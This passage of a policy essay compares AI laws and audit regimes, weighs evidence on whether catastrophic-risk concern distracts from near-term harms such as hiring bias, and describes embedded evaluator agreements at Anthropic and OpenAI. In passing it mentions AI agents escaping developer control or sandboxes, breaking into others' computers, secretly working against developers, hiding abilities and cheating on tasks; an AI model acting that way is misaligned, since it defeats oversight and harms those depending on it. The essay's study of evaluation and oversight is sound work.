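| Colorado SB 26-189 | Companies that make or use AI for important decisions about people | Unexplained or mistaken decisions | No auditor required | Yes, for notices, records and human review | 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
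| White House accord | Six companies | Risks from very advanced AI | An external auditor | No | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### What falls between the laws

Suppose people ask a general-purpose chatbot what salary to request in a job interview, and it suggests lower figures to women than to equally qualified men. No employer has used AI to make a decision, so this is unlikely to count as a high-risk use in the EU. Discrimination is not one of the Code's four named risks, so the developer has to test for it only if the developer's own search for risks identifies it as systemic. Colorado's law excludes chatbots that give information or recommendations if nobody intends them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. The laws of Illinois and New York apply only to catastrophes.

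An auditor could find this problem with the same kind of paired test used for CVs, but none of these laws clearly requires anyone to hire one unless the chatbot is large enough to fall under the Digital Services Act. Discrimination or consumer law might give the women a claim, but someone would have to discover the pattern first.

A related gap arises when a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into the same chatbot and asks for the best ten. Under the EU's Act, an employer that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a company that makes a high-risk system, including the conformity assessment. Colorado's exclusion may not apply, because the employer intends to use the chatbot for an important decision. But a recruiter in a hurry may not know about these rules, and the applicants may never learn that she used a chatbot. The developer could point to its terms of use,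 and the employer might lack the skill and data to assess the model.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models also leave a gap on the safety side, because they depend on the developer putting the model on the market. The Act's introductory notes exclude a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a coding agent it never plans to release, as long as the agent hasn't broken into anyone else's computers. The Illinois and New York laws handle this better because they apply to the internal use of frontier models, whether or not the developer releases them.

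The thresholds also leave out medium-sized harms. An agent that shut down a regional hospital's computers for a week might cause a few deaths and $50 million in damage, far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk in Illinois and New York. If the agent had escaped its developer's control, the deaths would make this a reportable incident. But the yearly audit in Illinois covers a developer's management of catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass it without assessing a failure of this size.

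## Does concern about catastrophic risk take attention from near-term harms?

The public doesn't seem to worry less about near-term harms after hearing about AI catastrophes. Three large experiments in 2024 found no consistent drop in concern. Legislatures may behave differently because they can deal with only so many problems in a session, but the evidence about them is much weaker. Illinois will require audits for catastrophic risk and not for discrimination, but this doesn't show that its legislators would otherwise have passed a law on discrimination.

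The claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and action away from near-term harms is known as the distraction argument. It has four steps:

1. Talk of AI catastrophe gains attention.
2. Attention is limited.
3. The attention that catastrophe gains comes at the expense of near-term harms.
4. Action on near-term harms therefore falls.

Few people dispute that catastrophic risk gets attention. In May 2023, many leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and newspapers covered it widely. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, which doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

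The third step is the most important. A legislator who becomes alarmed about AI might take the time from farming or road safety rather than from near-term AI harms. Suppose a committee spends four days a year on AI, all on near-term harms. After a scare about catastrophe, it spends ten days on AI, six of them on catastrophe. Near-term harms still get four days, although their share has dropped from 100 to 40 per cent. If the committee had kept to four days and given two to catastrophe, near-term harms would have lost half their time. Critics often point to the share of time and their opponents to the number of days, so both can be right about the same committee.

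The last step can fail too. A parliament might hold fewer hearings on hiring tools and still pass the bill it had already drafted.

### The case that it does

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how concern about extinction could take attention from near-term harms. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can't study everything, and people take cues from one another about what to care about, so attention tends to gather on one issue. They object to making extinction risk a global priority, but they don't call for an end to research on it.

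Richards and colleagues also argue that rules written with superintelligence in mind may work badly for other problems. A ban on publishing models openly might keep a dangerous system from people who would misuse it, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. This argument would hold even if legislators had unlimited time. Similarly, a strict limit on who may see a model's weights would protect the weights from theft, but it could also shut out an auditor trying to find out why the model ranks women's CVs lower.

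Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) use international meetings as their main example in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. They argue that the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, both in 2023, gave priority to speculative catastrophes and a narrow, technical idea of safety. They say this created a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers had documented and the ones governments discussed. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. Many of the papers dealt with bias.

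The review shows that governments had plenty of research on near-term harms to draw on. It doesn't show how much time the two meetings gave each subject, or what participants would have discussed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Nearly all the papers predate the summit, so they also can't show whether research on bias suffered afterwards.

The UK House of Lords said that exaggerated, apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024). The article objects that wealthy countries decide which fears count. It adds that the usual list of immediate harms doesn't adequately describe what AI could do to people in the global South either.

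The most thorough recent version of this argument comes from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but object to ranking them according to longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Combining this idea with expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, can make almost any present harm look small.

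For example, suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. On average, it saves 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today, and another million if we also count a trillion people who might live later. By this calculation, a law that protects 50,000 job applicants from unfair rejection is worth far less, and assuming a larger future population would widen the gap.

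Loi and colleagues think that work on the two kinds of harm could inform each other, but not while one side ranks them this way. They also object that the probabilities of AI destroying civilisation are experts' opinions, since they can't be based on observed frequencies. Dignity and rights are also hard to include in such a calculation. They suspect that the method gives more weight to dangers with a short, simple chain of causes. For example, human rights abuses could weaken democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against a later threat, but that is harder to model than an AI system with the wrong goals.

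This is a good argument against setting every priority by one speculative number, but it doesn't apply to everyone who worries about catastrophe. A person who cares only about people alive today, and who has never calculated an expected value, can still want auditors to check whether a coding agent can escape its sandbox.

Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, as evidence of influence. The fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people concerned about catastrophe gained access to a powerful office. Showing distraction would also require evidence that the office dropped work on near-term harms as a result.

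### Does the talk serve companies?

Many critics suspect that AI companies like talk of extinction because it doesn't threaten their profits. Loi and colleagues argue that profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can also appear responsible by funding safety research while avoiding questions about harms it is causing now. An editorial in *Nature* claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Price (2023) criticises the editorial at length in *Big Bang, Low Bar*.

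A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. Companies can also benefit from the distraction argument, so if motives were enough to discredit an argument, both sides would be discredited. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A vice president at Google wrote the Noema essay with three other people.

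The charge was also more convincing while catastrophe was purely hypothetical. California has since sued OpenAI over an alleged loss of control, and from 2028 Illinois can fine large developers that skip their yearly audits. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would now have reason to avoid drawing attention to catastrophic risk.

### What the experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result later.

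The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups.

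Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The main measures were whether AI could cause an outcome ("capability"), how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be ("impact"). The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. A positive number means people rated the risk higher after reading them.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | P value | Adjusted P value |
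|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
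| Immediate risks, capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The P value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign of a real effect. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four could pass that test by luck, and the adjusted value allows for this.

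The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but not that it was less capable of causing immediate harm. In the February experiment, they made people think it was more capable of immediate harm too. People in the June experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

One result does suggest distraction: in the May experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the adjusted P value just missed the usual threshold. The June experiment found no such drop. Its result deserves more weight because the experiment was larger and each person rated every statement, rather than one randomly chosen statement for each kind of risk, as in May. Still, the article's title is firmer than its findings, which Hoes and Gilardi call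 mixed.

Bias in favour of talk about catastrophe is unlikely to explain the results. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hoes's announcement of them, in which she referred to "sci-fi doom". Her conclusion in a University of Zurich press release was more careful than the paper's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

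### Why legislatures and newspapers may differ

The experiments measured how worried people were, but the distraction argument is mostly about what institutions do with limited time and space. A person can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten in a survey, but a newspaper editor can't put two stories in the same space, and a committee can't hold two hearings in the same hour.

The control group also read no headlines. In a newspaper, an article about extinction might replace one about a biased hiring tool, so a fairer comparison would include readers who had seen the article about the hiring tool. The experiments could not show the effect of months of coverage. They also took place when stories about losing control of AI had little to do with the news, before AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

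Politicians may not act on discrimination even if voters remain worried about it. They also listen to lobbyists, donors and colleagues, and a bill can fail because its sponsor moved on to another issue.

An analysis published online in late 2023 looked for distraction in policy, internet searches, social media and funding. Its author worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people who worry about catastrophe. The results were as follows:

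- President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as severe risks. Members of Congress also introduced bills on matters such as deepfakes and workers' rights.
- At the UK summit, three of the four round tables on risks concerned subjects related to existential risk. The other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national bodies were better placed to handle harms such as bias.
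- Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the alarm of spring 2023.
- Prominent critics of current AI harms gained followers on Twitter faster than before.
- The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its grant in 2021 had been $570,000 over five years.

The author also estimated how interest in existential risk affected other searches, allowing for interest in AI generally. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. For each standard deviation rise in interest in existential risk, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount. But these estimates hold only if no other hidden cause affected both kinds of search, and the release of a popular chatbot or a lawsuit could easily have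 affected both.

Each piece of this evidence is weak, as the author accepted. The analysis covers only some months after the alarm began, and grants and laws often take longer. Its findings make it implausible that interest in near-term harms collapsed immediately, but interest could still have shifted gradually afterwards. The summit is the best evidence of distraction on the list, though the organisers' explanation is reasonable if the other bodies did the work.

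Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rely partly on that analysis in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They divide the distraction argument into four effects that talk of catastrophe supposedly has, and ask whether each effect exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it distracts anyone from present harms.

| Claimed effect | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
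| It increases hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in both |
| It lets executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives have long done this in other industries, usually by playing risks down |
| It helps companies steer discussion towards the future | Companies still respond to current harms. Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and inaccurate pictures |
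| It makes politicians write laws about future systems | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The replies show that critics have often claimed that concern about catastrophic risk takes attention from near-term harms without demonstrating it. But this doesn't establish that there is no such effect, and some of the examples prove little. Google, for example, acted on pictures that anyone could see and mock. A model that ranks some job applicants lower without anyone noticing wouldn't embarrass its developer in the same way.

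Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which might do nothing against an existential risk. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the team was not entirely neutral.

Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. The EU's Code of Practice offers the clearest sign that concern about catastrophic risk may be displacing attention to near-term harms. Its drafters removed discrimination from the main list of risks, though they may simply have followed the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

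Colorado dropped its legal duty to prevent discrimination by algorithms, but the replacement law does not address catastrophic risk. The change is therefore a poor example of concern about catastrophe taking attention from near-term harms. Protection against those harms can shrink for reasons unrelated to fears about superintelligence, such as opposition from business or a change of government.

### The worry in reverse

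People who fear a catastrophe have the opposite complaint, that work on biased algorithms might turn out to have been pointless if AI systems escape human control. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) likens such work to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic to describe this view, but does not endorse it. The paper describes both camps as stereotypes that hide a lot of common ground.

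Price, a philosopher who helped run two Cambridge centres that study the future of AI and existential risk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, but the engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100.

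Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide to how much risk from AI is acceptable. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight. He would treat that as the most anyone should accept from a technology that could kill everybody. Wrongly dismissing such a danger would be far worse than investigating it needlessly, so he puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it.

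One objection is that this reasoning would justify endless work on any danger that somebody describes as terrible enough. Richards and colleagues compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. They point out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids, although an asteroid could wipe out humanity. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Loi and colleagues would answer that those probabilities are only opinions, so the dispute again depends on how large the risk is.

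His principle gives a good reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't show that the danger should come first. A legislature could pay for serious tests for loss of control and still devote most of its effort to addressing discrimination.

California provides one example of the reverse effect. Swoboda and colleagues report that when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, he argued that it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. He was also concerned about the burden on the state's AI companies. Concern about other harms therefore served as a reason to reject a safety bill, though it may not have been the deciding one.

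Richards and colleagues claim that concern about extinction takes attention from known harms but not the reverse, because work on known harms would also help prevent extinction. That is partly true. Bristow and colleagues list several remedies that both camps support, including stronger regulation and impact assessments. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that reducing present harms could also leave society better able to cope with other disasters. But a legislature that required only bias audits of hiring tools would learn nothing about a coding agent with access to too many passwords, and might think it had addressed the risks of AI.

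### Proposals for ending the dispute

Suppose a state legislature considers a bill that would require yearly independent audits of both the employer's hiring tool and the developer's coding agent. Some supporters care mostly about job applicants and others about loss of control.

In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommend an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on policies without agreeing on the reasons for them. They took the idea from constitutional law and think it suits cases where a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Stix had seen such a dispute firsthand while coordinating the European expert group that wrote the 2019 guidelines.

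Stix and Maas also draw on the history of other technologies. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the arms control treaty of 1972. In nanotechnology, a public quarrel in 2003 grossly oversimplified a complicated subject, and researchers lost a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. Neither case proves that unity was decisive, but a legislator is probably less likely to back a bill if its natural supporters are attacking each other.

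Supporters of the audit bill could agree that auditors must be independent, see the relevant records and publish their findings, without agreeing on how likely extinction is. Their agreement would be harder to maintain if opponents offered to accept half the bill. Someone who thinks catastrophe matters a thousand times more than near-term harms might give up the hiring audits to save the rest, and someone who thinks catastrophe is science fiction might give up the rest to save the hiring audits. To prevent this, the two groups would need to promise in advance to defend both halves.

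Some researchers suggest treating AI like any other source of risk. Companies commonly list the things that could go wrong, judge how likely and how harmful each one is, and respond in proportion. A chemical manufacturer, for example, prepares for a spill that could happen next month and plans for changes that could end its business in 20 years. It can tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it.

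Under the audit bill, an agency could use such a list to decide how deep each audit should go. It might require a check of every hiring tool's selection rates, because discrimination is common and fairly cheap to test for, and a much deeper inspection of the few developers whose agents could do enormous damage. People would at least have to state their assumptions openly, so others could challenge them. But they would still disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, and a guess can look like a measurement when it appears as a number in a table. Critics such as Loi and colleagues also see the choice of what goes on the list as political, so job applicants and workers would need a say in it alongside technical experts.

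Price recommends that the same community work on short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them. He argues that limited time and money make this more important, because separate groups of specialists may waste both. He also agrees with Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh that early decisions about a technology can restrict later ones. For example, if the audit bill gave developers a permanent right to withhold training records, it would hinder both kinds of auditor for years.

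A combined agency could still neglect one kind of audit. Its director might follow Price's own principle and send most of the inspectors to frontier developers, or send them all to employers because hiring complaints arrive every week. The bill could guard against this by setting a minimum number of audits of each kind and requiring the agency to publish how many it completed and how many hours they took. After a few years, people could also use those figures to check whether more attention to one kind of harm had meant less for the other.

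## Do the two compete for the same money, auditors and access?

Work on near-term harms and work on safety compete most visibly in public institutes and AI companies, where safety has recently done better. In 2025 the British government announced that its AI institute would not focus on bias. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices, mainly to look for dangerous abilities and misbehaving models. It is hard to tell whether the people and money that went to safety would otherwise have gone to bias audits, because hardly anyone has published figures.

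### The public institutes

When Rishi Sunak's government set up the UK AI Safety Institute in 2023, he wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. "It will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", the government announced in its press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In the same release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

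The statements are consistent if the institute had never done much about bias, in which case the government removed a mandate more than a working programme. The government gave no figures for the staff or money the institute had spent on bias, so the announcement doesn't show how much work stopped.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with these harms. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) replied to that point in a letter to the chair of parliament's science committee, saying his department was handling bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination.

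Dividing the work like this is reasonable in principle. But the institute's staff test leading models before release, and funding for a fairness project doesn't by itself give anyone the same early access to models.

The change covered both present harms and more distant ones. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from criminals. The institute's first grant fund after the change offered up to £200,000 for research on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping control of capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

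AI Now, a research organisation that often criticises the industry, had a different objection. It saw the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI, which carry their own security risks.

On 3 June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security. The department said the new centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and would look for hidden flaws in rival countries' systems.

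The table compares what the two governments assigned to their institutes in 2025:

| Subject | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Yes | Not named |
| Loss of control | Yes, as a risk from the models themselves | Not named |
| Foreign models | Yes, models from anywhere | Yes, especially those of adversaries |
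| Bias | Expressly not a focus | Not named |

These remits describe what each body is responsible for, not which tests it has completed. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both bodies, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Staff from the UK institute helped run the 2025 exercise on models that hide their abilities, so the institute has kept working on control.

Carvao (2025) saw the American change as a retreat from reducing long-term risks and from public accountability, in favour of speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed it as the old mission under a new name. Both are partly right, since the centre still tests for weapons and cyberattacks but now has a duty to promote American industry. Neither government said it was dropping work on bias to prevent human extinction, so the changes are weak evidence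 for the distraction argument. But they show that a public body with scarce expertise can leave out one kind of harm.

### How many auditors, and how much money?

There seems to be no reliable count of the people who audit AI for either kind of harm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a film's estimate that fewer than 200 people work specifically on AI safety, compared with more than 20,000 trying to build general AI. A film is a poor source for such a figure, and many safety researchers aren't auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports only that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. New York City examined 32 companies' bias audits, but it is hard to tell from that how many qualified bias auditors there are.

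The largest sum on the safety side comes from Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate frontier AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that would be at least $400 million a year, roughly 900 times the Ford Foundation's 2023 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League, which works out at about $440,000 a year.

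This comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets a forecast by two large companies against a single grant to one charity. It also leaves out what employers and platforms pay for compulsory audits, for which there is no published total. But even a hundred grants of that size would come to only $44 million a year.

Spending more on safety doesn't necessarily mean spending less on bias. Anthropic, for example, might never have given the money it spends on safety to a group that tests hiring tools. Competition for donations is more likely, since a foundation that pays for tests of AI agents could have paid for bias audits instead. Researchers who can run experiments on language models could work on either subject, so a well-funded safety organisation might hire people a bias auditor needs. Someone would have to track grants and careers over several years to find out how often this happens.

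### When the audited company pays

An auditor paid by the company she audits has a reason not to upset it. If she fails an employer's hiring tool, the employer can choose a more lenient auditor next year. This problem affects both kinds of audit, and strict rules about her methods don't remove it.

Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal, would audit the auditors. It could take away their accreditation, which would give them a reason to be strict even with clients who pay well.

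Several ways of paying auditors were in use by late 2026. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says that in the long term money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Developers could all pay into a pooled fund and an independent body could choose the auditors, so no company would hire its own auditor. Such a fund could also pay for bias audits, unless its rules limited it to safety.

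METR relies on donations and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave, isn't taking payment for its work at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

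Donors to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage co-founded to promote frontier AI audits, include Coefficient Giving and several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but no current executives. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the money, and that five AI companies had offered free use of their models. He did not set out a formal rule against taking companies' money. Having many donors makes AVERI less dependent on any one of them, but it helps less if most of them share the same priorities.

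In September 2026 more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on the independence of evaluators working inside AI companies. They wrote that these evaluators should not belong to a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, so it seems to fail the second condition. But Accenture knows how ordinary businesses use AI, so it may be better placed than a safety laboratory to notice problems with a hiring tool.

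### Evaluators inside the developers

Access can influence an auditor even when she takes no money. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". If a developer can withdraw that access, an evaluator may soften her report to keep it.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised "employee-like access". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

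The companies' main worry was that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make auditors scarcer in a field that already has so few qualified people.

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table also includes SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

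| Evaluator and host | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | The lowest of three tiers | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and limits apply to what staff say |
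| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks, with a few models and selected tests | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems that arise during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

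Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the September promises. Anthropic's other partnerships are at an earlier stage, with less access and weaker publication rights, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

OpenAI's agreements fall short of what Altman described. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, added that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. An auditor might learn from those messages that staff had dismissed an alert.

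OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. It is also giving outsiders material that few have seen before, including unreleased models and training data. But Zvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

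In October OpenAI fired three safety employees. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an auditor.

### Do bias researchers get the same access?

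None of the agreements in the table is about discrimination. Transluce studies child safety and manipulation in its other work, so it has some of the expertise to examine near-term harms. But its OpenAI pilot covers deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

Earlier tests followed a similar pattern. The outside assessments OpenAI lists for GPT-5 covered subjects such as long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs as testers with early access to its o3 model. Both lists give only examples, so bias researchers may also have had early access. No developer seems to have published how many access requests of each kind it received and refused, but the available evidence suggests that security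 testers get more access.

Unequal access matters less for some bias audits than for others. A paired test of CVs needs only the released model, and the employer has the records of real hiring decisions. But an auditor would need the developer's help to find out whether the model's training data caused a bias, or whether a planned update would make the bias worse.

Auditors who work without an invitation also need protection, since a company might close their accounts or sue them. Brundage and colleagues propose legal "safe harbors" for safety researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. A legislature would need to define "safety" broadly enough to cover testing for discrimination.

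### What sharing access could save

Suppose an agency has 100 audit-days to examine the model behind both the hiring tool and the coding agent. Two separate audits each need 20 days to arrange access, which leaves 60 days for testing. A joint audit needs 25, which leaves 75. If the agency divides the testing equally, each subject gets 37.5 days of testing instead of 30.

The gain depends on the auditors' skills. Suppose the joint team consists of security specialists who achieve only half as much per day on hiring as a bias auditor would:

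| | Separate audits | Joint audit with both skills | Joint audit without bias expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days arranging access | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Days testing | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Useful days on the coding agent | 30 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Useful days on hiring | 30 | 37.5 | 18.75 |
| Total useful days | 60 | 75 | 56.25 |

The team spends 15 more days testing but gets less done overall. On hiring, it would have to be 60 per cent as effective as a specialist to match the total from the separate audits, and 80 per cent as effective to leave job applicants no worse off. The agency could add a bias specialist, but finding and briefing her would cancel the saving if it took 15 days.

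The saving also depends on one company holding the evidence. If the auditors need another 15 days to get the employer's hiring records, they are back to 60 days of testing.
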